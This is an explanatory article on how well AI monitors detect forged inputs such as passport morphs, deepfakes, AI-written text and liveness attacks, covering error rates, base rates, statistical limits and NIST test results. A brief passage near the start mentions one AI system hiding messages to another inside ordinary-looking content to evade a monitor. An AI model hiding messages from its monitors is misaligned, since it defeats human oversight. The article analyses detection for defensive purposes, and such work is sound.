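# Can AI Monitors Reliably Detect Inputs Forged by Other AI Systems?

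## What a forgery detector does and how its errors are counted

Forgery detection means deciding whether an input, such as a photograph, video, text or computer record, is genuine. Software does a growing share of this work, partly because inputs arrive faster than people can inspect them and partly because other software now makes many of the forgeries. People who rely on detection software need to know how often it accepts forgeries as genuine and how often it flags genuine inputs as forged.

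Some passport offices let applicants submit their own photographs. An applicant can use a phone app, desktop graphics software or a generative AI model to blend their face with an accomplice's. If the office puts the blended picture in a passport, both people can travel on it, because it resembles each of them closely enough to pass a border guard and a face recognition system. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), taking the photograph under supervision removes much of the threat. An office that cannot do that can run detection software on every photograph, but the software must then judge a picture of unknown history, sometimes with no other information.

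The office's software is a monitor, an AI system that examines an input and either accepts or flags it. A forged input is an image, video, text or record that someone made or altered so that a monitor takes it for something it is not. A genuine input is what it claims to be (biometric standards say "bona fide"). An altered input is not necessarily forged. The international standard on blended photographs, ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), classes compression, cropping and beautification as "modifications" and reserves "manipulation" for changes meant to mislead. A detector can examine the altered pixels but not the intent behind them, so it can flag photographs that were altered with no intent to mislead.

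Forgers can get past a monitor in several ways. The oldest is to hold an artefact up to the camera, such as a printed face, a tablet screen or a silicone mask. A morph is a photograph blended from two or more faces so that each person can pass as its subject, as in the passport case. In an injection attack, the forger bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the system behind it. Forgers can also use generative models to produce whole images or texts and pass them off as photographs or human writing. One AI system can also hide a message to another inside ordinary-looking content, so that a monitor reading the same text finds nothing wrong.

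### From a score to a decision

A detector first converts its input into a numerical score. Developers usually train it on examples labelled genuine or forged until it gives high scores to one group and low scores to the other. For example, NIST tested 82 liveness detection algorithms, which decide whether a camera is viewing a living person or an artefact (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). Each algorithm scored images from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack), with 0 meaning that it could not tell. When an algorithm failed to process an image, NIST treated the failure as suspicious and recorded a score of +1.

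The system flags any input that scores above a threshold and accepts the rest. Its miss rate is the share of forged inputs that it accepts as genuine, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags as forged. In liveness testing, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) calls these rates APCER and BPCER. The corresponding names in morph testing are MACER and BSCER.

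In practice, the scores of genuine and forged inputs overlap, so no threshold eliminates both errors, and moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Total variation distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, limits how well any detector can perform. An algorithm from the company Cyberlink shows how large the tradeoff can be. On one type of attack, which NIST did not disclose, it missed 13% of forgeries when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of genuine images. When the threshold was moved so that the same algorithm missed only 1% of forgeries on the same images, it flagged 20.7% of the genuine ones.

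The operator therefore has to decide where to set the threshold, based on how much harm each kind of error does. Ngan and colleagues contrast automatic border gates, where nearly every traveller is honest and a queue forms behind each false alarm, with access to bank accounts, where one missed fraud may do more harm than annoying many customers. A passport office is also limited by its staff. If 5,000 photographs come in each day and the reviewers can investigate 50, the office can handle a false-alarm rate of about 1% and has to accept the miss rate that comes with it. Ngan and Grother suggest setting a high threshold in this way where an office judges morphs to be rare. They suggest a lower one for remote enrolment if the applicant can easily go to a supervised site instead, because a false alarm then only means that an honest person has to make a trip.

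### What AUC and equal error rate leave out

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of forgeries caught against the share of genuine inputs flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random forgery as more suspect than a random genuine input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every forgery scores as more suspect than every genuine input.

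A detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at a particular threshold. Suppose a detector scores 2% of genuine photographs, perhaps the heavily retouched ones, above every forgery, and scores every forgery above the other 98%. Its AUC is 0.98, but at a threshold that permits 1% false alarms it catches no forgeries, because it flags only genuine photographs from honest applicants.

Tests have found detectors that usually score generated images higher than real ones but still miss most of the generated ones. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on deliberately hard examples. One of them, LASTED, had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images at its default threshold, because it scored almost all images, real or generated, below that threshold. Another, DMID, had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one generator but caught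 only 35% of them. An operator could catch more by lowering the threshold, but choosing how far to lower it requires labelled samples of the forgeries the detector will face, and the operator may have none from a new generator.

Some detectors have the opposite fault. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which compared 36 detectors of faked images, found several that called nearly every image fake. These catch the forgeries but are useless because they also flag nearly all the real images. AUC and the quality of the default decision mostly rose together across the detectors, so a low AUC is a good reason to reject a detector, but a high AUC is only a reason to examine it further. The share of forgeries caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as 1%, is more useful to an operator. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes this figure because a detector with a strong AUC may be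 unusable at a conservative threshold.

The equal error rate, common in biometrics and in work on fake speech, is the error rate at the threshold where a detector's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate. Few operators would choose that threshold. An equal error rate of 2% means 20,000 false alarms on a million genuine photographs. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing speech detectors, also points out that evaluators find this threshold separately for each test set, using the correct answers. A deployed detector has to use one threshold, fixed in advance, for every input, so equal error rates tend to make detectors look more accurate than they would be in use.

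A detector's score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the inputs it scores 0.9 are forged. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, treats calibration and the choice of threshold as part of any proper evaluation. A well-calibrated detector can lose its calibration when forgeries become more or less common, because the chance that a suspicious input is forged depends on how common they are.

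### Why most alarms can be false

If 1 in 10,000 of a million inputs is forged, a detector with a 99% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of the 100 forgeries. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. The reviewers therefore receive 10,098 flagged inputs, of which 99, or less than 1%, are forged.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of inputs that are forged, d the share of forgeries caught (one minus the miss rate) and f the false-alarm rate, then

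share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Raising d from 99% to a perfect 100% moves the answer from 0.98% to 0.99%. To make even half the flags right, f has to fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the frequency of the forgeries themselves. The same detector looks very different where forgeries are common:

| Share of inputs forged | Forgeries caught | Forgeries missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
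|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 91.7% |

When 1 input in 10 is forged, a flag is strong evidence and a reviewer can act on it, but the detector misses 1,000 forgeries, compared with one in the first row. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences, because the detector is right about 99% of inputs in every row. In the first row, a monitor that accepted every input without examining it would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

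*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument into computer security by applying it to software that watches a network for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be true, and Axelsson thought security staff would by then have learned to ignore them. Axelsson didn't measure how staff respond, but the judgement is hard to dispute.

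A detector can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. In the first row of the table, it narrows a million inputs to about ten thousand, which include 99 of the 100 forgeries. If a second check of those inputs had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the inputs it flagged would be forged. Independence is hard to achieve, since two detectors trained on similar forgeries may well misclassify the same photographs. The steps that Ngan and Grother recommend after a flag mostly bring in new information, such as the applicant's earlier passport photographs or, as a last step, a new photograph taken in front of an official.

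Passport offices don't know which row of the table applies to them, because nobody knows how common morphs are. The known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. An office would need a good detector to estimate how common morphs are, and without that estimate it can't tell what share of its detector's flags are correct.

### What "reliable" has to mean

A monitor is reliable if it misses few forgeries at a false-alarm rate its operator can tolerate. It must also keep doing so on forgeries from unseen generators, after ordinary processing such as compression, and against a forger who adapts to the detector. The acceptable miss rate depends on the arithmetic above and on how much harm a miss does. Each of the other conditions is included because detectors that did well without it have failed when a test imposed it, or because leaving it out would give an attacker an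 obvious way to evade the monitor.

An unseen generator is a forging tool or model whose output was absent from the detector's training data. *PulseGuard* (2026) reran an older deepfake detector whose developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face-swapped video. On newer forgeries, in which software animates a talking face, the detector's AUC was 0.576, and it did no better than chance on three of the seven generators. ISO/IEC warns in its liveness standard against applying error rates measured on one set of attack tools to another, and for this reason NIST tests on data that developers have never had.

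Ordinary processing matters because few inputs reach a monitor unaltered. Websites compress images, and some passport offices accept printed photos, which are then scanned. Printing and scanning can remove the visible traces of a morph. Processing can also damage genuine inputs in ways that resemble forgery, so it can raise both error rates. When Gushchin and colleagues applied chains of compression, blur, noise and similar changes to their hard images, average AUC across the detectors fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

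A detector's average detection rate is a suitable measure when forgeries arrive at random, but when a forger can adapt to the detector, the worst case matters. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten types of artefact, each presented 100 times. One system detects every presentation of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can use it to get through every time. The second system would stop the same attacker 85% of the time, whichever type they used. A test can only sample the attacks its designers thought of, so it may miss the worst case.

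Cost also matters, because a forger who can always succeed may not try if it is too expensive. The offense-defense balance is the relative cost of forging and detecting at a given success rate. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses such a balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. If a passport authority spends $1 million on detection and a forger needs $10,000 to get half of all attempts accepted, the ratio is 100. A higher ratio means attacks are easier. The ratio applies only to that success rate and level of spending, and it can change when both sides spend more.

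Garfinkel and Dafoe use software flaws to show how equal growth in effort can help the attacker first and the defender later. Suppose a system has ten flaws, both sides search at random, and the attacker can exploit any flaw it finds that the defender has not. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, and if each finds all ten, none. The advantage shifts to the defender only because the number of flaws is finite. A forger's options may not be. ISO/IEC estimates that known materials alone yield tens of thousands of distinct kinds of fake fingerprint, and developers keep releasing new image generators. If new methods appear as fast as defenders learn the old ones, the advantage may never shift to the defender.

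## The statistical limit on telling forged from genuine

A detector can only use differences between what forgers produce and what honest people submit. If a photograph is as likely to come from a forger as from an honest applicant, no algorithm can tell from the photograph which of them submitted it. Statisticians can measure this overlap, which limits the accuracy of every possible detector.

### Two distributions and the distance between them

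In statistical terms, a detector tests which of two probability distributions an input came from. One gives the probability of each possible input when the source is genuine, and the other gives the probability when the source is a forger.

Suppose a detector can distinguish only three kinds of photograph, by skin texture:

| Skin texture | Share of genuine photographs | Share of forged photographs | Difference |
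|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Ordinary | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Smooth | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, here 20 points, or 0.2. In symbols, with the sum running over every possible input x,

TV = ½ Σ |p_real(x) − p_forged(x)|.

TV also equals one minus the overlap. The two groups above share 20% + 40% + 20% = 80% of their probability, so TV is again 0.2. A TV of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means no input could come from both.

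TV limits detectors because it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. However complicated a detector is, it flags some set of inputs. The forged distribution's probability for that set is the detection rate (the share of forgeries caught), and the genuine distribution's is the false-alarm rate. Therefore

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV.

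Flagging only the smooth photographs catches 40% of forgeries and wrongly flags 20% of genuine photographs, a gap of 20 percentage points. Flagging the ordinary ones too catches 80% of forgeries but wrongly flags 70% of genuine photographs, which narrows the gap to 10 points.

When TV is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 21% of forgeries, and many will catch far fewer. In the skin-texture example, such a detector can flag only one in 20 smooth photographs, so it catches 2% of forgeries. A detector could reach 21% only if the whole difference between forged and genuine photographs came from a flaw that a fifth of forgeries had and no genuine photograph did.

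In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the same limit as an error rate. When forged and genuine inputs are equally common, the smallest average error any detector can achieve is (1 − TV)/2. For a TV of 0.2, that is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A better algorithm can bring a detector closer to this limit but not below it.

### The limit on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this reasoning to AI-written text and proved that for any detector

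AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The right-hand side is the area under the line "false-alarm rate + TV", with the line capped at 100%. The proof works for any two distributions, so the bound also applies to photographs and computer records.

| TV | Most forgeries caught at 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 90% | 0.99 |

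The last row shows that ordinary standards are demanding. A detector can catch 90% of AI-written essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the distributions of AI and human essays overlap by no more than 11%.

Even the best detector may not reach the AUC in the table. With a TV of 0.2, its AUC can range from 0.60 to 0.68, depending on how forged and genuine inputs differ. It is 0.68 if a fifth of forgeries are unmistakable, the forger cannot imitate a fifth of genuine inputs, and the rest are indistinguishable. In the skin-texture example, it is 0.61.

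Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder because better language models would imitate human text more closely. In a small artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the web pages it was trained to imitate. There are far too many possible texts to calculate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

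That is weak evidence about real text, because merging words into groups can only hide differences. The full texts may have stayed very different while the grouped sequences converged. Developers also don't always want a model to write like an average person. A model that helps people write better English, for example, may write differently from them because it writes better.

### Many samples from one source

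Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often sees more than one sample. An investigator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. What matters then is the total variation distance between two distributions over whole collections of posts, which grows with the number of posts.

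Their proof works by counting. If TV for one post is 0.2, there is some set of posts into which AI posts fall 20 percentage points more often than human ones. Suppose that 40% of AI posts and 20% of human posts fall in it. The detector counts how many of an account's posts are in the set and flags the account if the share is above 30%. With more posts, the share settles closer to 40% or 20%, and a mistake becomes less likely. For n independent samples, a standard inequality limits each of the two error rates to exp(−nTV²/2), which gives

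TV over n samples ≥ 1 − 2exp(−nTV²/2).

If the TV between forged and genuine inputs is 0.2 for a single sample, it is at least 0.73 for 100 samples taken together and at least 0.96 for 200. With 200 samples, the counting detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate are each below 2%. It needs 231 samples to guarantee that both are at most 1%. The required number grows with the inverse square of the single-sample TV, so the same guarantee takes about 23,000 samples when that TV is 0.02.

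Chakraborty and colleagues also treat Sadasivan's upper bound on AUC as always achievable, which the skin-texture example contradicts. Their main conclusion still holds, because as TV over the collection approaches 1, the best detector's AUC also approaches 1, whatever the shape of the distributions.

The guarantee is weak when there are few samples. At a single-sample TV of 0.2, the formula's guaranteed value for 45 samples is below the 0.2 that a detector already has from one. TV over n independent samples also cannot exceed 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ. In this example, two samples give at most 0.36, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 37% of forgeries. A passport office with one photograph, or a teacher with one essay, usually can't collect a hundred more.

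Chakraborty and colleagues count each sentence as a sample, so one essay supplies many samples. But sentences in an essay depend on each other, and dependent samples carry less new information. In the extreme case, 200 copies of one post reveal no more than the first. To cover dependent text, Chakraborty and colleagues increase the required number of samples by an amount that grows with the size of each group of related sentences and with how strongly those sentences depend on each other. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) models text as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and proves that the influence of earlier states fades exponentially in the chains it considers. An essay that develops one argument from start to finish may not fit this model.

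The samples must also come from one source. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the bound to machine text that is partly human-like, and shows that the human-like part does not count towards the sample size. If half of 200 passages are human-like and the detector can identify them, it has 100 useful samples and the guarantee falls from 0.96 to 0.73. If each passage has an even chance of being human-like and the detector can't identify the human-like ones, TV per passage falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the guarantee for all 200 falls to 0.26.

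Experiments support the claim that more text helps detection. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave detectors longer passages, AUC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. In another test, a simple word-counting classifier improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81 if the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width. Part of the gain probably came from training the classifier differently on pairs.

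### When genuine inputs vary

The discussion so far has assumed a single distribution of genuine inputs, but honest people differ in how they write. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works out what follows when a university doesn't know how a particular student writes. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the TV between their essays and its output is 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students wrote themselves. Across the whole university, it would falsely flag at least 7.5% of honest essays.

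The university might instead insist that no student face a false-alarm rate above 1%. If even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the AI's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland applies the same inequality as Sadasivan and colleagues to a separate problem, the variety among honest writers, which remains even if AI writing never improves and the average student is easy to distinguish from a machine. The 10% and 0.05 are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

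High false-alarm rates alone don't show that the overlap is large. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and the rate dropped to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing. The detectors had apparently relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. A different team later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported that they separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers.

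A detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV but no upper bound. If the detector correctly classifies a fraction a of a test set with equal numbers of forged and genuine inputs, TV is at least 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.8. A detector that does no better than chance is compatible with any TV, because a better one might succeed on the same inputs. The limit is therefore hard to use in practice, since showing that TV is small requires an argument that no better detector exists.

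### The forger who matches the real distribution

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gave the idea of an undetectable forgery a precise form. It introduced a method of training two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Training rewards the discriminator for correct estimates and the generator for samples that mislead the discriminator.

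For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminator. If it gives an input the value D, its average reward on that input is proportional to p_real log D + p_forged log(1 − D). This is largest when

D = p_real / (p_real + p_forged).

The formula gives the probability that an input is real when real and forged inputs are equally common. This probability is 0.60 for rough skin texture, 0.56 for ordinary texture and 0.33 for smooth texture. If a detector flags the inputs with the lowest probabilities first, no other detector can catch more forgeries at the same false-alarm rate.

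If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, p_real equals p_forged for every input, so the formula always gives 1/2 and TV is 0. More training cannot help the discriminator, because the input contains no information about its source. Cachin's theorem on hidden messages is based on similar reasoning and uses a related measure of distance between ordinary content and content that carries a message.

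Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best at exactly this point, but their proof that training gets there assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator trained to its optimum at every step. They acknowledge that a real generator can produce only a limited family of distributions, and that fully training the discriminator at each step would take too much computation. In practice, a discriminator may output 1/2 because it is bad at telling forged from genuine.

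Two papers from 2025 draw much stronger conclusions from the ideal case. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) calls the contest inherently asymmetric because no discriminator can beat a perfect generator. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes AI text detection as a passing phase that ends when models come close enough to human writing. Both are right about the endpoint, but neither shows whether or when generators will reach it. *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites structural bottlenecks that keep language models from capturing the full distribution of human text, and its conclusion relies on the expectation that developers will remove them.

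Generated images seem to be getting closer to real ones. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators released over four years and found that accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76%. If the test had equal numbers of real and generated images, 76% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.52. Detection at that distance is error-prone but far from impossible.

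Hashmi and colleagues also argue that content alone can't establish where an image came from, since a generator may have memorized a real photograph and be able to reproduce it exactly. This rules out certainty about any such image, but it has little effect on average error rates if generators rarely produce exact copies. The researchers propose testing whether any known generator can faithfully reconstruct a given image. If one can, a claim that the image is authentic is open to doubt.

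A forger's aims may also conflict with matching the distribution of genuine inputs. For example, a morphed face photo has to resemble two people, which most genuine photos don't. The detector can fully use this constraint only if it has another photo of one of those people.

### What a trusted reference adds

A trusted reference is information that the forger did not control, such as a photograph taken under supervision. A detector that sees both the suspect input and a reference compares distributions over input-reference pairs. The total variation distance (TV) between these distributions is at least as large as the TV for the input alone, because the detector could always ignore the reference. The size of any increase depends on how closely the reference is related to the input.

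Extra information can make forgeries much easier to detect. Suppose a theatre prints a random four-digit code on each ticket and records which code belongs to which ticket number. A forger who knows the format can print tickets whose numbers and codes follow exactly the same distribution as real ones. For an inspector who sees only the ticket, TV is 0. For an inspector who can also check the code against the theatre's records, TV for the same forged tickets is 0.9999, because the forger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each code.

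The records help only while the forger can't see or change them. A forger can get past the check by copying a real ticket, including its code, or by adding entries to the records. Even a secure reference is useless if it is unrelated to the input. Differential morph detection depends on both conditions, because it compares a passport photograph with a trusted picture of the applicant.

A secret key at the source works in much the same way. The source uses the key to put a pattern in its output, and a detector with the right key can check for that pattern. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) therefore defines what a verifier observes to include the image, keys and other side information. Watermarks use this principle to make a generator's output easier to recognize, which increases TV for anyone who can read the mark.

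By contrast, processing genuine and forged images in the same way, as when a website compresses them, can lower the TV between them but cannot raise it. Gao and colleagues give the example of two drawing programs that produce identical pixels. Someone who receives the code can tell which program made the picture, but the picture alone is not enough.

A monitor may also be able to gather evidence by asking questions. Schnell contrasts a detector reading a finished essay with a teacher who asks the student to defend it. The teacher can choose each question based on the previous answer, looking for one that the essay's real author would answer differently from a student who didn't write it. The limit still applies to the whole conversation, but the TV may be much larger for the conversation than for the essay. The teacher will still make some errors, since some students who wrote their own essays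 will be nervous or inarticulate.

### Detectors with limited computing power

A large TV doesn't guarantee a practical detector, because the best detector may require more computation than anyone can perform. The standard example is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that can stretch 128 random bits into a million bits that look random. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the TV between its output and truly random strings is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could try every starting value and almost never be wrong. For a well-designed generator, nobody knows a feasible way to do better than guessing.

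Language models also use pseudorandom numbers to choose their words, and Sadasivan and colleagues extend their bound to text produced this way. The set of texts that a model can produce may differ greatly from the set that true randomness would allow, but a detector can't use that difference if it can't reconstruct the starting value. Even a well-trained detector can therefore perform far below the limit set by TV.

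A forger's limited computing power can also help the defender. The source can sign a document digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature exists for every document a forger might write, but without the private key the forger has no known feasible way to compute it.

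## Liveness detection: is the camera seeing a living person?

A face has no equivalent of a digital signature, which can prove that a document came from the holder of a key. A bank that opens accounts online usually has only a selfie from the customer's phone, so its liveness detector has to look for physical differences between a living face and an artefact.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote identity check that uses three programs. One examines the identity document, another matches the selfie to the document's photograph, and a third checks liveness. The matching program should stop an impostor who shows their own face, and the liveness detector should stop one who holds up a good photograph of the real customer.

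### What the software looks for

A passive detector analyses a photo or video already taken, without requiring the user to do anything more. The software finds the face, usually crops the picture around it and passes the result to a neural network. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, uses squares of 224 by 224 pixels. The network learns from labelled examples to distinguish live faces from fakes. Earlier detectors used hand-designed rules to measure texture and motion, as Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*.

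Several physical cues distinguish printed photos, screens and masks from real faces. Paper and silicone reflect light differently from skin, and a printer leaves fine dots. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera sensor's grid and produce ripples called moiré patterns. The picture may also show the edge of the photograph or tablet and the fingers holding it. A print is flat, so some networks learn to estimate depth from a single image. In a video, the nose of a turning head shifts relative to the ears, whereas a print moves as one piece.

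No cue works on every artefact. A silicone mask over the whole head has depth, moves with its wearer and has no border or pixel grid, so the detector has to rely mostly on texture.

An active detector asks the user to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. A printed photo can't move, and an old recording is unlikely to show the right movement at the right moment if the system chooses the action at random. Like a trusted reference, a random challenge adds information that the attacker did not control. However, these challenges take time, and some honest users fail them.

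Special hardware can measure properties that ordinary software has to infer. A time-of-flight sensor measures the distance to each part of the face by timing reflected light, which reveals a flat print. A near-infrared lamp and camera show how a surface reflects light outside the visible range, where many screens look very different from skin. A phone can also flash its display and check that the face reflects the changes. These methods require control over the device. Ngan and colleagues point out that a passport office can't rely on them when a shop takes the applicant's photo with a standard camera.

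The result is a score, which the system compares with a threshold, and its error rates depend on where that threshold is set. In 2021 the organisers of LivDet-Face, a series of public competitions, asked for scores from 0 to 100 and fixed the threshold at 50. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021), most entrants returned only 0 or 100, apart from a code for images in which they found no face, so nobody could work out how those detectors would have done at a stricter or laxer threshold. Incode (2026), an identity verification company, announced that it had won the video category of the 2026 competition, but a first place only ranks a detector against the other entrants.

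### Laboratory tests under ISO/IEC 30107

The ISO/IEC 30107 standard defines a presentation attack as showing a biometric sensor an artefact, or part of a human body, to interfere with the system's policy. The definition covers people who want to pass as someone else and people who only want to avoid recognition. The part of the standard on testing requires a separate miss rate for each kind of artefact but sets no passing threshold.

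Commercial laboratories run tests under the standard and sort attacks into levels by the money, skill and equipment they require. iBeta's *Unikrew PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports that none of 750 attacks on a phone app succeeded. Tests at higher levels can be much smaller. Biometric Update's trade news article *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* describes one with 100 attacks and 50 genuine transactions. The attackers used four kinds of artefact to imitate five people. The product blocked every attack and accepted every genuine transaction.

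A detector can score perfectly in a small test and still have a fairly high error rate. If it makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That limit is 0.4% for 750 attacks, 3% for 100 attacks, and 6% for 50 genuine transactions, which is more than many operators would accept. If each of BixeLab's four artefacts accounted for 25 attacks, the miss rate for any one of them could be above 10%. The true limits are higher than these, because repeated trials with the same few people are not independent. Companies also have little reason to publicise a test they failed.

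### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

The main public baseline for passive software is still the 2023 test by NIST. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still photographs. The nine types of attack were all public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only the types that several developers' algorithms detected well and identified the rest by number.

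NIST tested all the algorithms on the impersonation task, in which the attacker wants to pass as a particular person. For 27 of them, developers also submitted a version for the evasion task, in which the attacker wants to avoid recognition, for example as someone on a watchlist. NIST also tried fusion by adding the scores of four algorithms and applying a threshold to the total. The table gives miss rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

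| Attack | Impersonation: best algorithm | Impersonation: four combined | Evasion: best algorithm | Evasion: four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Print or replay | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Print or replay, cropped | 0.5% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 10% | 62% | 26% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Type 2 | – | – | 12% | 1% |
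| Type 5 | – | – | 0% | 4% |
| Protective face mask | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Type 9 | – | – | 5.2% | 0.3% |

NIST's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the zero miss rates. NIST estimated them by resampling the same images, and resampling a set without any misses always gives zero. The silicone-mask set had only 207 images, so even if they were independent, the best algorithm's true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%.

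The "best algorithm" also changes from row to row, so an operator can't get every result in the column by buying one algorithm. One algorithm from the company ID R&D missed no prints or replays and had the lowest miss rate on cropped ones, but it missed 42% of Type 4 attacks and 42% of Type 7 attacks, so an attacker could use either of those types.

Typical algorithms were far worse than the best. On Type 1 in the impersonation task, the tenth-best missed 47%, and more than half of the 82 missed about 90% or more. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that flagged images at random would miss 99%.

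The evasion results show that an algorithm can miss fakes that it detects when looking for impersonation. Cyberlink's better algorithm missed 1% of silicone masks when looking for impersonation and 60% of the same images when looking for evasion. Ngan and colleagues conclude that developers may have designed the two functions for different attacks. Operators therefore need to know which function a product's advertised miss rate refers to.

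The rankings also depended on the choice of threshold. One of iProov's algorithms had the lowest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, when the miss rate on Type 1 was held to 1%, but it was among the worst of the 82 algorithms when the false-alarm rate was held to 1%.

### Why cropping raised the error rate

NIST tested the algorithms on two versions of the same 1,417 print and replay images. In the original version, the frame of the photo or tablet and the subject's hands were usually visible. For the second, NIST zoomed in until they were out of view, and error rates rose for every algorithm. The share of attacks missed rose from zero to 2.8% for Idemia's best algorithm and from zero to at least 6% for one from Alice Biometrics.

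This is probably because the networks had learned to treat straight edges and fingers as signs of an attack. Those signs are reliable when visible, but they depend on how someone held the artefact rather than on its surface. Without them, the algorithms had to use subtler evidence such as texture and moiré patterns.

Software that crops every picture to the face discards what surrounds it. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) studies faces printed on clothing, which a face recognition system may detect instead of the wearer's. The paper's detector checks whether the face is in a plausible position, and it caught every attack in the one database used. An ordinary detector can then examine the cropped faces that pass. The two checks use different parts of the picture, so they are less likely to fail together.

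### Why four algorithms did better than one

Fusion missed fewer attacks than the best single algorithm in four of the six impersonation categories, and both had a miss rate of zero in the other two. The gain was largest on Type 1, where the four algorithms missed 7%, 10%, 13% and 18% of attacks on their own but only 0.4% in combination.

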